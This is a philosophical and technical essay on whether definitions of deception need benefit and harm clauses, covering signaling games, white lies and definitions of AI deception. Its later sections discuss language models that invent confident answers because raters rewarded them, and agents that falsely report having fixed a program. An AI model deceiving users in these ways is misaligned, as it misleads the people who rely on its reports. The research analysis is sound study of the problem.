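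The sixth experiment included a case much like our patient's. Participants imagined that their spouse was dying of cancer and that the doctor had mentioned a new treatment, knowing the spouse was too sick to receive it. Some read that the couple had told the doctor they preferred hope to complete candor, and others read that he had never discussed it with them. Across this and two other stories, 388 participants gave liars who knew the person's preferences an average moral rating of 4.54, and those who didn't know them 3.99. No one rated an honest doctor, so we can't tell whether participants would have thought better of one. In the last experiment, 206 participants rated liars slightly higher when the story confirmed that they meant well, but the doctor's ratings didn't improve significantly.

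### When people accept being deceived

According to Levine's *Community standards of deception*, people want to be deceived when they think deception prevents unnecessary harm. The paper identifies eight rules that most people follow about when deception is acceptable. Chicago Booth quotes one participant who would want the truth about whether they looked all right for a night out if they were still at home and could change. If they were already out, an honest "no" would only ruin the evening.

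By this standard, it matters whether the patient could do anything with the truth. He could visit his daughter, so the harm of telling him isn't unnecessary. If he would do nothing differently, he might accept the lie. Levine says that liars often approve of lies that the people they deceive object to, but that the two sides largely agree when the truth would clearly do unnecessary harm. Le and Chopik (2025) similarly report in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* that negative feedback can help people grow and can strengthen relationships, especially if it comes in a form they can accept, but that telling someone you dislike their gift can do needless damage.

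*Selective (dis)honesty* (2025) compares what people approve of with what they choose. Its preprint describes two studies in which 886 participants judged people giving feedback on poor work. Participants thought people who gave overly positive feedback were more moral than honest ones, but preferred honest feedback for themselves and for others. Science in Poland reports that about 70 percent would choose an honest person to evaluate their own performance. But they were more inclined to choose someone who would lie when the feedback was for a person who took criticism badly.

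That last choice is itself paternalistic, because it reflects what participants thought was good for a sensitive person, who might have wanted the truth as much as they did.

### Harm to the receiver's own judgment

If the patient discovers the lie, he may object that it wasn't the doctor's decision to make. This is a different complaint from saying that things turned out badly. It supports the following argument:

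1. It is for the patient to decide how to spend his last months.
2. To decide this for himself, he needs the relevant facts, unless he has chosen to do without them.
3. By lying, the doctor replaces his judgment about what is good for him with hers.
4. Living by your own judgment is part of what makes your life go well, whatever it leads to.
5. So the lie makes his life worse in one way, even if the outcome is good.

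Lupoli and colleagues make a related point when they describe lying as an attempt to control someone else's view of the world. They say philosophers from Kant to Sissela Bok have opposed deception on such grounds. But someone could accept that the doctor shouldn't have lied and still reject step 4, which turns the objection into a claim about harm.

In the fourth experiment, people were less satisfied even when a lie got them what they wanted. This doesn't clearly support this step, because everyone found out about the lie, and the argument is supposed to apply even if the patient dies believing his doctor. Receivers also didn't feel that every lie violated their autonomy. Lupoli and colleagues suggest that because people would have chosen an unequivocal lie themselves, they don't object to it. This can't be the whole explanation, since some people in the fourth experiment got the option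 they would have chosen and were still less satisfied than if the sender had been honest.

The payoffs can easily include the harm of discovering the lie. If peace of mind from the lie raises the patient's payoff by 4, and discovering the lie lowers his payoff by 10, he gains on average as long as the chance of discovery is below two in five.

The harm of having his judgment overridden is much harder to include in the payoffs. Suppose another doctor misreads a scan and sincerely tells a patient with three months to live that he may have a year. The two patients are equally ill and believe and do the same things, but only the first doctor has overridden her patient's judgment. We let payoffs depend on the receiver's beliefs for the student whose teacher reassured him about his essay, but here they would also have to depend on why the sender sent the signal. We would then need to know whether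 she was deceiving him before we could fill in the payoffs, which are supposed to help us decide that.

Suppose we include this harm anyway and call it k. If the lie otherwise benefits the patient by g, he is worse off overall whenever k is greater than g. If k is small, some well-meant lies still leave the receiver better off, but the verdict depends on a number nobody knows how to measure. Someone convinced by the argument might say that no amount of comfort can make up for k, or that the harm clause requires only some loss, not an overall loss.

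Nearly every deception of a person then meets the harm clause. Praising someone's bad haircut counts as harming him, and so does lying to get him to his own surprise party. The main exceptions are deceptions the receiver has agreed to, as when a patient has asked his doctor to keep his hopes up whatever the scans show. Removing the clause would therefore not change the verdict on most human lies. The clause might still make a difference for meerkats, if a false alarm doesn't violate a meerkat's autonomy.

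One reply is that wronging someone is different from harming him. If your neighbor takes your car overnight without asking and returns it with a full tank, he has wronged you but left you better off by a tank of gas. A doctor who answers her patient's question truthfully may harm him without wronging him, by causing him three months of dread. On this view, the doctor who lies wrongs her patient by making a decision that was his to make. Whether she also harms him depends on how his last months go. So there is no reason to include k in the payoffs, which measure how well each player does, not how the players ought to treat each other.

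This reply works if we measure the patient's good by his fitness or by how he feels. It works less well if we measure his good by what he would want if informed, because he may want people not to deceive him. The lie then goes against one of his preferences even if he never finds out, so it harms him as well as wronging him.

Not every lie harms its receiver on this measure, though. Levine's participants wanted others to deceive them when the truth would hurt them for no good reason. A harm clause based on informed preferences would therefore still separate lies the receiver would accept from lies he would object to. But a doctor who has never discussed the matter with her patient may not know which kind she is telling.

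## Whether the harm clause should be dropped

We could avoid disputes about what is good for a receiver by dropping the harm clause from definitions of deceptive signaling. Fallis and Lewis, Birch, and Artiga and Paternotte all recommend this, but for different reasons.

### The case against the clause

Fallis and Lewis think the most important reason, which Fallis had already given in 2015, is that the clause doesn't help explain why anyone sends a misleading signal. The argument goes roughly as follows:

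1. Some signals mislead a receiver only by accident, and a definition of deception has to exclude them.
2. If the definition doesn't mention intentions, it can exclude accidents only by requiring something that explains why the sender sends the signal.
3. The receiver's loss doesn't explain this.
4. A condition that doesn't help to exclude accidents isn't needed.
5. So the definition shouldn't require the receiver to lose.

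Premise 3 has exceptions, but they give little reason to keep the harm clause. Suppose two drongos compete for a territory, and one gives false alarms that keep the other from feeding. The caller gets no food, but a hungry rival is easier to drive off. The rival's loss helps explain the calls, but only because the caller gains from it, and the benefit clause already covers that gain.

Premise 4 is harder to accept. The requirement that the signal mislead the receiver doesn't exclude accidents either, but Fallis and Lewis certainly wouldn't drop it. The harm clause might also serve another purpose, such as excluding non-accidental signals that aren't deceptive.

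Fallis and Lewis also object that the clause rules out deceiving someone for his own good, which people often do when they tell white lies. How much the clause rules out depends on the baseline for harm. Birch takes harm in Maynard Smith and Harper's definition to mean a loss of survival or reproduction. Biologists don't call a behavior cooperative if it harms the recipient in this sense, so the definition excludes all cooperative deception.

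Skyrms's clause excludes fewer cases, because it compares the receiver's payoff with what it would get if it knew the truth. The animal that hears a leopard alarm for a snake benefits from the warning, but would have done better knowing about the snake. It therefore counts as harmed under Skyrms's clause, and the alarm can still be deceptive. The clause does exclude the babblers' foodless calls if approaching the adult is the best thing a fledgling can do.

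Dropping the harm clause doesn't automatically allow a definition to include altruistic deception. If the signal must still increase the sender's own survival or reproduction, the definition excludes a sender who reduces hers to help the receiver. Fallis and Lewis avoid this by counting benefits to the sender's genes, while Birch drops the benefit clause as well.

The critics disagree about how much ordinary examples such as white lies should count. Artiga and Paternotte prefer a definition that agrees with science and common sense about which cases are deceptive, since otherwise most researchers would be deeply confused about their own subject. But several of those researchers include harm in their own definitions, so it isn't obvious whether this argument favors dropping the harm clause or keeping it. Birch gives little weight to intuitions about the everyday word. Biologists already use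 "altruism" and "spite" in technical senses, and they could do the same with "deception".

Birch judges a term by whether it guides research productively, and he worries that biologists who define deception by harm will overlook animals that benefit from being misinformed. He doesn't consider this worry decisive, and the babblers are only weak evidence for it, because Raihani and Ridley discovered the foodless calls without describing them as deception. The lack of a label may still have kept others from looking for similar cases. The main worry about dropping the clause is that the definition would then include too much, which can also misdirect research.

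### A shared signal between partners

Suppose two fishermen divide their catch equally. One stands on a cliff, where he can see whether a shoal is off the north shore, in the east cove or in the west cove. The three locations are equally likely. He has a red flag and a blue flag for telling the other, the skipper, where to take the boat. Since both men always get the same payoff, each cell below gives one number.

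| Where the shoal is | Go north | Go to east cove | Go to west cove | Anchor between the coves | Stay in the harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North shore | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| East cove | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| West cove | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

Without a flag, the skipper stays in the harbor because he would average 5 there, compared with 4.7 by anchoring between the coves and 3.3 by going to any one of the three places.

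The lookout raises the red flag for the north shore and the blue flag for either cove. After a red flag, the skipper goes north and gets 10. After a blue flag, the shoal is equally likely to be in either cove. He would get 5 on average by going to one of them, but he gets 7 for certain by anchoring between them, so he does that. The men average 8, which is the best they can do with two flags. If the lookout kept one flag for the east cove and used the other for the north shore and the west cove, they would average 6.7.

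Now suppose the shoal is in the east cove and the lookout raises the blue flag. The probability that it is in the west cove rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Since it isn't there, the flag carries misinformation in Skyrms's sense, and the lookout sends it systematically. Each man gets 7, compared with 5 without the flag and 10 if the skipper had known where the shoal was.

| | No-signal baseline | Full-knowledge baseline |
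|---|---|---|
| Result for each man | Gains 2 | Loses 3 |
| Skyrms's definition | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Skyrms's definition without the harm clause | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Misleading in the accuracy sense, plus sender benefit | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

The lookout does better by sending misinformation than by sending no signal. The skipper does better too, so only the harm clause keeps Skyrms's definition from counting the lookout as a deceiver. If the baseline is instead full knowledge, the lookout does worse, so the benefit clause already excludes the case.

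Under the accuracy-based notion, the baseline doesn't matter, because the flag isn't misleading. It brings the skipper closer to the truth, just as the empty cup does for someone looking for the ball.

The best argument for the harm clause is that, together with the benefit clause, it ensures that players who always get the same payoff never count as deceiving each other. Whichever baseline we use, one can't gain while the other loses. Neither clause is enough alone. With only the benefit clause, the blue flag counts as deceptive when the baseline is no signal, and with only the harm clause, it counts as deceptive when the baseline is full knowledge.

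But this guarantee also covers an animal that gives a leopard alarm for a snake, if the caller and listener always get the same payoff. When animals first use the alarm this way, it does mislead the listener.

Under the accuracy-based notion, that alarm can count as misleading while the blue flag does not. But the flag is harder to classify as not misleading when the three places aren't equally likely. Suppose the shoal is off the north shore 30 percent of the time, in the east cove 22 percent and in the west cove 48 percent. The skipper still does best to stay in the harbor when there is no flag and to anchor between the coves when there is a blue one.

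When the shoal is in the east cove, the blue flag raises the probability of the true state from 0.22 to 0.31, so accuracy improves on the logarithmic measure. But the Brier measure of inaccuracy rises from 0.93 to 0.94, because most of the probability taken from the north shore goes to the west cove. The lookout has therefore misled his partner by the Brier measure, and he gains 2 more than he would with no signal.

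Fallis and Lewis ask how merely eliminating a false state could take anyone further from the truth, but on the Brier measure it sometimes does. To conclude that the blue flag is never deceptive in such games, they would have to reject that measure or find another reason why the lookout isn't a deceiver. Birch raises the more practical worry that field biologists would struggle to apply any of these measures.

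Another reason to keep the harm clause is that deception seems to involve taking advantage of somebody. If a definition requires only misinformation and a gain to the sender, it may put a drongo that steals a meal in the same category as a sender that does the receiver a favor. Skyrms's distinction between weak and strong deception would still separate them. But a receiver can lose something without being exploited, as when a meerkat runs from an honest false alarm.

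### Birch's alternative

Birch agrees that deception is a kind of exploitation, but thinks that a sender can exploit a receiver without harming him. She does so by using a response that he has for some other reason. On his definition, a signal S sent in state X is deceptive if and only if:

- (a) S gets the receiver to do something, B.
- (b) S gets him to do B not because B benefits receivers in X, but because B benefits them in another state, X′, and S makes X′ more probable.
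- (c) The sender sends S in X as part of a strategy.
- (d) Selection has maintained this strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that result when receivers do B in X.

Condition (a) means that a signal the receiver ignores doesn't deceive him. Condition (b) replaces the harm clause. Its "because" refers to the history of the response. Receivers do B because it had good results in X′, so selection or learning reinforced it. Doing B in X doesn't explain the response in this way, even if it happens to benefit the receiver this time. Conditions (c) and (d) replace the benefit clause by excluding accidents and mere side effects.

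At one point, Birch states the asymmetry more strongly, saying that doing B in X must have produced no feedback to selection or learning. This is too strict for long-running deception. When predators eat male fireflies that approach their flashes, they select against approaching. Condition (b) should exclude only effects that help explain why receivers still respond.

The blue flag doesn't meet condition (b), because the skipper anchors between the coves on the strength of a choice that has yielded 7 whether the shoal was in the east cove or the west. The flag is therefore not deceptive, and we don't need a baseline or a measure of accuracy to see this. The same is true with the unequal probabilities that caused trouble for the Brier measure.

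Suppose instead that the shoal is in the east cove only 10 percent of the time and at each of the other places 45 percent. After a blue flag, the skipper now does best to go to the west cove. When the shoal is in the east cove, he goes to the wrong place because going there usually pays, so condition (b) holds. But neither man gains anything from this response, so it can't be what maintains the lookout's habit of raising the blue flag for the east cove. Condition (d) fails, and the flag still isn't deceptive. (This treats learning as a form of selection, as we must if the definition is to apply to fishermen.)

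Firefly mimicry meets all four conditions. Males fly toward a flash because doing so has led males to mates; approaching a predator has never helped them. A flash raises the probability that a mate is present, even when all the predators copy it. The predators' flashing is an inherited strategy that persists because it attracts males, which the predators eat.

So the established mimicry is deceptive on this definition, although not on the accuracy-based notion. Birch counts this in his favor because biologists regard such mimicry as a core example of deception. But the first predator to copy the flash doesn't meet condition (d), since selection has not yet maintained its strategy. His definition, like the functional one, therefore has the odd result that the first male killed this way wasn't deceived.

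Condition (b) also helps explain why deception usually harms experienced receivers, even though the definition doesn't require harm. If receivers regularly benefit from doing B in X, this benefit will probably become part of why they do it, as with climbing trees to escape snakes, and the signal then stops being deceptive.

With condition (b), we can drop the harm clause without counting the blue flag as deceptive. If we keep Skyrms's notion of misinformation and measure benefits against no signal, we still need the clause. The drawback of the alternative is that biologists have to find out why receivers respond as they do, which may be no easier than measuring accuracy. They can test a learned response by controlling what young animals experience, but if the response is inherited, they have to infer how it evolved.

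*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte 2023), partly a reply to Birch's criticism of their earlier account, also defines deception without requiring harm. They now treat deception as a kind of mimicry. A deceptive trait has the function of causing the same representation in the receiver as the thing it copies would, but with false content. A stick insect, for example, makes a predator represent a branch where there is none.

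Viceroy and monarch butterflies also resemble each other, but their resemblance is mimicry without deception because both taste unpleasant, so a predator that avoids either isn't misrepresenting anything. The blue flag presumably isn't deceptive either, since it doesn't copy anything. But this definition relies on false content, which Birch wanted to avoid.

### Fair arrangements with deceptive signals

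Under the two payoff clauses, signals between partners who always get the same payoff can't count as deceptive, but signals between partners whose interests differ slightly still can, however fairly the partners treat each other. Martínez argues this using *rate-distortion theory*, the part of information theory about how much information is needed to keep errors within a given limit.

In information theory, an encoder turns a message into a signal, which passes through a channel, and a decoder turns it into an output. Martínez points out that a sender-receiver game has the same structure. The sender encodes the state and the receiver decodes the signal into an act. The payoffs show how good an act is as an output for each state, so we can convert them into a measure of error, or *distortion*:

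distortion = (highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

The best outcome has a distortion of 0 and the worst has a distortion of 1. The *rate* measures in bits how much the receiver's acts depend on the state:

rate = Σ P(s, a) × log₂ [P(a | s) / P(a)]

where the sum runs over all combinations of state s and act a. The *rate-distortion function* gives the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a chosen limit.

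In a version of Lewis's game with three equally likely states, both players get 1 if the act fits the state and 0 if it doesn't. If the receiver guesses without a signal, the rate is 0 and the average distortion is 2/3. To be right every time, the players need a rate of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

When sender and receiver have different payoffs, each has a separate measure of distortion. Martínez examines which pairs of distortions they can achieve together in the first mating game, where payoffs run from 0 to 10. The table shows four of the arrangements in which neither the female nor the male could do better on average without the other doing worse.

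| Arrangement | Female's distortion | Male's distortion | Female's average payoff | Male's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the female | 0 | 0.133 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Equal distortion | 0.107 | 0.107 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Midpoint | 0.267 | 0.067 | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Best for the male | 0.533 | 0 | 4.7 | 10 |

Another possible fair compromise is the arrangement closest to zero distortion for both. Martínez gives its distortions as 0.017 for the female and 0.130 for the male, although the line he describes gives about 0.031 and 0.125. Either way, it is close to the female's best arrangement, which he considers a very good solution for both.

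The female's favorite arrangement, in which terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal, has a rate of 0.92 bits. The male's favorite, in which amphibious and aquatic females share one, has the same rate, and no arrangement in this game needs a higher one. The two arrangements differ in which information the female provides. Martínez concludes that if something is wrong with the female's favorite, it isn't that she provides too little information.

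His main example is the midpoint, where an amphibious female sends the beach signal 30 percent of the time. Sending it meets all of Skyrms's conditions for deception, including the harm clause, yet the arrangement gives both sides an equal share of the possible gains.

The sources of the male's losses make the harm clause look even less useful. He averages 0.67 less than he would with full knowledge. Amphibious females who send the beach signal account for only 0.2 of this, because he loses 2 each time and they make up one encounter in ten. The other 0.47 comes from terrestrial females who send the same signal. He also loses 2 in each of these encounters, but the signal doesn't misinform him, because it raises the probability of the female's true type from 1/3 to 0.7 and lowers the probabilities of the other two types.

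The same payoffs can arise without any misinformation. As Martínez notes, we can always produce a given pattern of acts by having the sender reveal the state and the receiver mix between acts. At the midpoint, the male would know each female's type. He would take terrestrial females to the beach 70 percent of the time and to dry land otherwise, and amphibious females to the water 70 percent of the time and to the beach otherwise. Everyone would get the same payoff as before, and the male would lose just as much compared with his best act, but nobody would be deceiving him. So we can't infer from the gains and losses whether there has been deception.

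Martínez objects to calling a single signal manipulative when it is only part of a code, though he doesn't reject Skyrms's definition. Anyone who also finds it wrong to call the midpoint deceptive could adopt Birch's definition. The male goes to the beach because it yields 8 with both terrestrial and amphibious females, so condition (b) fails.

Davis agrees in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* that when signals have no propositional meaning, nothing distinguishes statements from commands, so senders and receivers can each manipulate the other.

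He imagines a public health agency that advises people not to get filtered face masks during a pandemic, because panic buying would leave too few for doctors. The advice seems dishonest if we take it as an attempt to tell people how to avoid disease, but unobjectionable if the agency is only trying to get the best acts in each state of the world. A harm clause wouldn't settle the matter, because somebody who goes without a mask and falls ill has lost by following the advice, while the public as a whole may gain from having healthy doctors. One reader replied that the agency would also lose credibility, and with it some influence over how people respond to its next announcement.

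Davis is willing to call one signal in a shared code deceptive, though he accepts that this may seem strange. He distinguishes signals designed to reflect the facts that matter for a decision from those designed "to control other agents' decisions." This distinction doesn't depend on whether anyone loses, but it is hard to apply to the midpoint, where the signals exist to produce particular acts and those acts are a fair compromise.

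Another reader suggested judging deception against how most senders use the same signals. Their use usually helps people who take the signals at face value, and deceivers depend on the trust this creates. This proposal is close to Birch's asymmetry. People follow the agency's advice about masks because following such advice has usually protected them, whether or not it does this time.

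## Benefit and harm in definitions of deception by AI systems

Researchers who study AI systems have much the same reason as biologists to define deception without intention, because nobody knows whether a language model intends anything. Some took their definitions from the study of animals, and others adapted the traditional philosophical one. Like the biologists, they disagree about whether deception must benefit the sender or harm the receiver, but few of them require harm to the receiver.

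In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) borrow Searcy and Nowicki's definition almost unchanged. They keep the benefit clause because it distinguishes deception from error. Developers may never eliminate all false statements, which have many causes, including chance, but they may be able to remove the incentive to deceive because they choose what a system's training rewards. Kenton and colleagues don't require the receiver to be harmed. They want to know whether an AI system's statements are true even when a false one would help the user, so white lies count as deception. Their one change is to extend the definition to withholding a signal. Searcy and Nowicki exclude this partly because they don't expect most signaling animals to cooperate, whereas people expect an AI system to cooperate with its user.

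Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli started from the philosophical definition instead. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate their account, on which S deceives T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision
2. T has a false belief about the proposition
3. S does not believe the proposition

All three conditions concern behavior. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

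Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaler is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. She defends or retreats, and the target, who can't see how strong she is, decides whether to attack. The signaler gets 2 if he doesn't attack, plus 1 if she defends when strong or retreats when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaler or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium she always defends, and he attacks only if she retreats. A weak signaler who defends gets 2 instead of the 1 she would get by retreating, and the target gets 0 instead of 1.

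The definition has no payoff clause, but its test for intention compares payoffs. The sender earns 2.9 on average by always defending and would earn 2.8 with an honest policy. If the target were guaranteed not to attack, the honest policy would earn her 3, so she would prefer it. She therefore defends to stop him from attacking. This test is close to a benefit clause with an honest-signal baseline, except that the sender's payoffs can include anything she cares about. Even an agent that cared only about the target's welfare could deceive him.

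The target needn't lose, and whether he does in this game depends on the baseline. He loses 1 compared with having full knowledge but nothing compared with receiving no signal, since he would have spared her anyway. Every signaler defends, so his probability that she is strong also stays at 0.9. He has a false belief in the behavioral sense, but she hasn't misled him in the accuracy-based sense.

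*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The outcome could be winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating text, and it doesn't have to benefit the system or harm anyone. The definition excludes accidents because the false beliefs must come from a regular pattern of behavior that is explained by the pursuit of that outcome.

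*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025), a later survey, brings the benefit clause back in a weaker form. The receiver must respond rationally to what he believes, and his response must bring the sender an "actual or potential" gain. Almost any response might benefit the sender eventually, so allowing potential gains means the clause excludes very little. The survey also doesn't specify a baseline for the gain. Under its definition, the receiver's belief must differ from the sender's but need not be false, so a sender who tries to mislead someone and accidentally tells him the truth still counts as deceiving him.

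Most other recent working definitions require neither benefit to the sender nor harm to the receiver. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, counts a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes deception as an attempt to mislead with untrue information. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) says that deception typically benefits the deceiver but does not require it to. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a test in which one AI agent knows which room is fatal, the risk of harm comes from the game itself. The test records deception when that agent steers another agent toward the room, or endorses a plan to do so without having warned about the room.

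*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adapts Ward's conditions to algorithms and also drops the intention requirement. An algorithm is deceptive if it causes someone to act as though a false proposition were true, while not operating as though it were true itself. Without the intention requirement, accidents can count as deception. For example, a software bug might make a navigation app's map slow to update, so that it shows a closed bridge as open although the app's route planner already avoids it. A driver who trusts the map acts as though the bridge were open, while the app does not operate that way, so the app meets the definition.

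### Regret as a measure of deception

A harm clause has an obvious attraction for engineers, because they can turn the receiver's loss into a number and train a system to reduce it. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by the listener's *regret*, which is how much worse he does than if he had never heard the speaker. For a single decision in state s, we can write this in the notation used earlier as

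Regret(s) = Receiver(a₀, s) − Receiver(a, s)

where a₀ is what the listener would have done on his prior beliefs and a is what he does after the message. In a longer interaction, we add up the differences over all the steps. (Their printed formula subtracts the other way round, which contradicts their explanation of it.) The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. This is a harm clause with the no-signal baseline, and there is no benefit clause.

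In their example, Sam is selling a house to Luca. Suppose viewing the house is worth 10 to Luca if it has a garden and −5 if it doesn't, because he will have wasted an afternoon. Staying at home is worth 0. Luca thinks there is a one in five chance of a garden, so viewing the house is worth −2 on average and he would stay at home. Sam falsely tells him that there is a garden. He believes her, views the house and gets −5 instead of 0, so his regret is 5.

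"Reward" in the formula can also mean the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, which gives a second kind of regret. The probability Luca assigns to there being a garden rises from 0.2 to 1, but there is no garden, so his error increases by 0.8. The table compares the two kinds of regret in four versions of the story.

| What happens | Regret in payoff | Regret in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sam lies, and Luca would have stayed at home | 5 | 0.8 |
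| Sam lies, but Luca thought a garden 40 percent likely and would have gone anyway | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sam lies, but an unexpected roof terrace makes the visit worth 8 | −8 | 0.8 |
| Sam honestly believes there is a garden | 5 | 0.8 |

Measuring regret in payoffs makes Sam's lie neutral if Luca was coming anyway and altruistic if Luca happens to like the terrace. Measuring it in accuracy handles both cases better. But neither measure distinguishes the lie from the honest mistake in the last row, because regret depends only on what happens to Luca.

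*Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) describes a case where a machine might mislead someone for his own safety. A self-driving car that means to go first displays a false intention, and a human driver gives way because of it, leaving a longer gap between the vehicles. If we count only the driver's safety, his regret is negative even though the car misinformed him.

Another paper on AI systems that model each other, *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), compares the victim with an agent that reasons more deeply about the deceiver and can see through the bluff. This baseline varies with how much the deceiver's strategy reveals. If Sam says every house has a garden, a buyer who sees through her keeps his prior beliefs, as in the no-signal baseline. If she mentions gardens only when they exist and otherwise talks about the kitchen, he can work out the truth, as in the full-knowledge baseline.

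### Whether people judge deception by harm

Abdulhai and colleagues tested their 2024 measure by asking 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was, from 1 to 5. Each person rated ten interactions in each of three settings: a house sale, a consultation with a nutritionist, and small talk between coworkers. The table shows how strongly each kind of regret correlated with the ratings. The combined measure uses both kinds, with weights fitted by regression.

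| Setting | Payoff | Accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutritionist | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The loss in accuracy predicted people's ratings better than the loss in payoff in every setting. Combining the two improved the predictions, especially where accuracy alone did poorly. Judging by the squared correlations, adding payoffs explains about 4 percentage points more of the variation in ratings for the house sale, 7 for the nutritionist and 9 for the colleagues. Some of this improvement may come from the fitting, since a regression with an extra variable always fits its own data at least as well, and the paper doesn't report a test on new ratings.

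Even a real improvement wouldn't show that deception requires harm, because people may think a harmful lie is more deceptive than a harmless one and still count both as deception. To test the harm clause, researchers would have to ask whether people call a speaker deceptive at all when the listener loses nothing.

In a paper on dialogues between language models, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, leave payoffs out. They still test something called "deceptive regret", but it now measures how far the listener's beliefs move, whether toward the truth or away from it. Their own proposal is *belief misalignment*:

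Misalignment = (final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth) / number of the speaker's messages

The distance is the sum of the listener's errors about each feature of the world, such as whether a house has a garden. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs.

Twenty people rated 60 of these dialogues. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.74 with the size of the belief change. Three measures based on a language model's judgment of each statement had lower correlations: 0.67 for counting deceptive statements, 0.61 for counting false ones and 0.58 for rating deceptiveness. These results support defining deception by its effect on the listener's beliefs, but the study did not measure the listener's losses for comparison.

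Belief misalignment also has its own defect, because a true statement can offset a lie in the total. Suppose a house has a garage but no garden, and a buyer assigns each a probability of 1/2, so his errors add up to 1. The seller says that the house has both, and he believes her. He is now right about the garage and completely wrong about the garden, so his errors still add up to 1 and the misalignment is zero. But if he treated the two features as independent, his probability for the actual combination has fallen from 1/4 to 0. On the accuracy measures that Fallis and Lewis discuss, she has misled him badly.

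### What a trained model can gain

A benefit clause for AI systems has to specify what counts as a benefit. Kenton and colleagues suggest a lower loss or a higher reward, which are the scores that training uses to adjust the model. They think this is easier to measure than an animal's fitness because developers choose the scores. But benefit could also mean success at the model's current task or a gain for its developer.

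Suppose a chatbot doesn't know when a minor treaty was signed. During training, human raters didn't check the dates it gave, so they scored invented dates 0.8 when the chatbot stated them confidently. They scored "I don't know" 0.3. After training, the chatbot gives a user an invented date.

If the benefit is *reward in training*, the chatbot gained 0.5 by inventing dates instead of being honest. If training is over, it gains nothing from this user. The benefit clause must therefore refer to past rewards, as definitions based on a signal's function do. The behavior was rewarded because the raters made mistakes, but it now misleads the user.

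How the false answer earned its reward also matters. The rater would have given the answer a low score if she had known the date was false, so the chatbot gained by misleading her. Now suppose an automatic grader scores a math problem using an answer key that contains an error. The wrong answer earns full marks only because it matches the key, and nobody believes anything false. A model trained this way will repeat the error and may mislead users, but it wasn't rewarded for misleading anyone. The model resembles the drongo that gives alarm calls to startle moths.

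Park and colleagues count it as deception when language models repeat common misconceptions, for example that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. A model that learns to predict text gets a lower loss by reproducing the misconceptions in that text, and a lower loss is an outcome other than the truth, so this fits their definition. Kenton and colleagues would probably disagree, because their definition requires the receiver's response to benefit the sender, and a reader's worry about arthritis doesn't lower the model's loss. They would call the statement an error, which seems the better description.

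If the benefit is *success at the task*, the invented date is also an error, since the task was to give the right one. A sales agent's lie about a garden does count as deception, because it helps to sell the house. Even in sales, it can be hard to tell whether misleading people helps with the task. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small model to mislead buyers less, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version. Its task reward was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Another version, trained on filtered dialogues, scored 0.25 on misalignment and still earned a reward of 0.52, so much of the standard version's misleading behavior may have been unnecessary.

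This reading leaves out some of the cases that worry people most. An agent that falsely reports fixing a program gains nothing at the task, because the program is still broken. Under the benefit clause, the report would therefore be a mere error, although *AgentDecept* counts it as deceptive.

*The developer's gain* is easier to find. A satisfied user may keep paying for the chatbot, and Chen and colleagues count continued use and good evaluations among the benefits to the sender. But a company can also profit from a mistake that training did not encourage. Its profit helps explain the false answers only if the profit affects which models the company trains or releases. In that case, the developer is like the hunter with the decoy duck, who benefits from a deception that the decoy carries out.

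Kenton and colleagues mention a fourth possibility, which is to infer the model's objective from how it behaves in situations unlike its training. If the chatbot turns out to pursue approval, it gains whenever a false date pleases the user. But if our only evidence that it seeks approval is that it tells pleasing falsehoods, it would be circular to use that objective to show that the falsehoods are deceptive.

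Reward in training is the reading that best fits the clause's purpose, provided the model earned the reward by misleading someone. Chen and colleagues propose tests that could check this. They call a false answer deceptive if it becomes more likely as its reward increases, recurs in similar situations, and is rewarded because of what the receiver believes and does. An invented reference that happens to impress one user fails these tests. The invented treaty dates would pass if the chatbot had learned to produce them because raters believed them. The answer-key error fails the last test because no belief was involved.

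### Harm in the EU AI Act

European law does require harm before it bans deception by an AI system. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, which are not binding, divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
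2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

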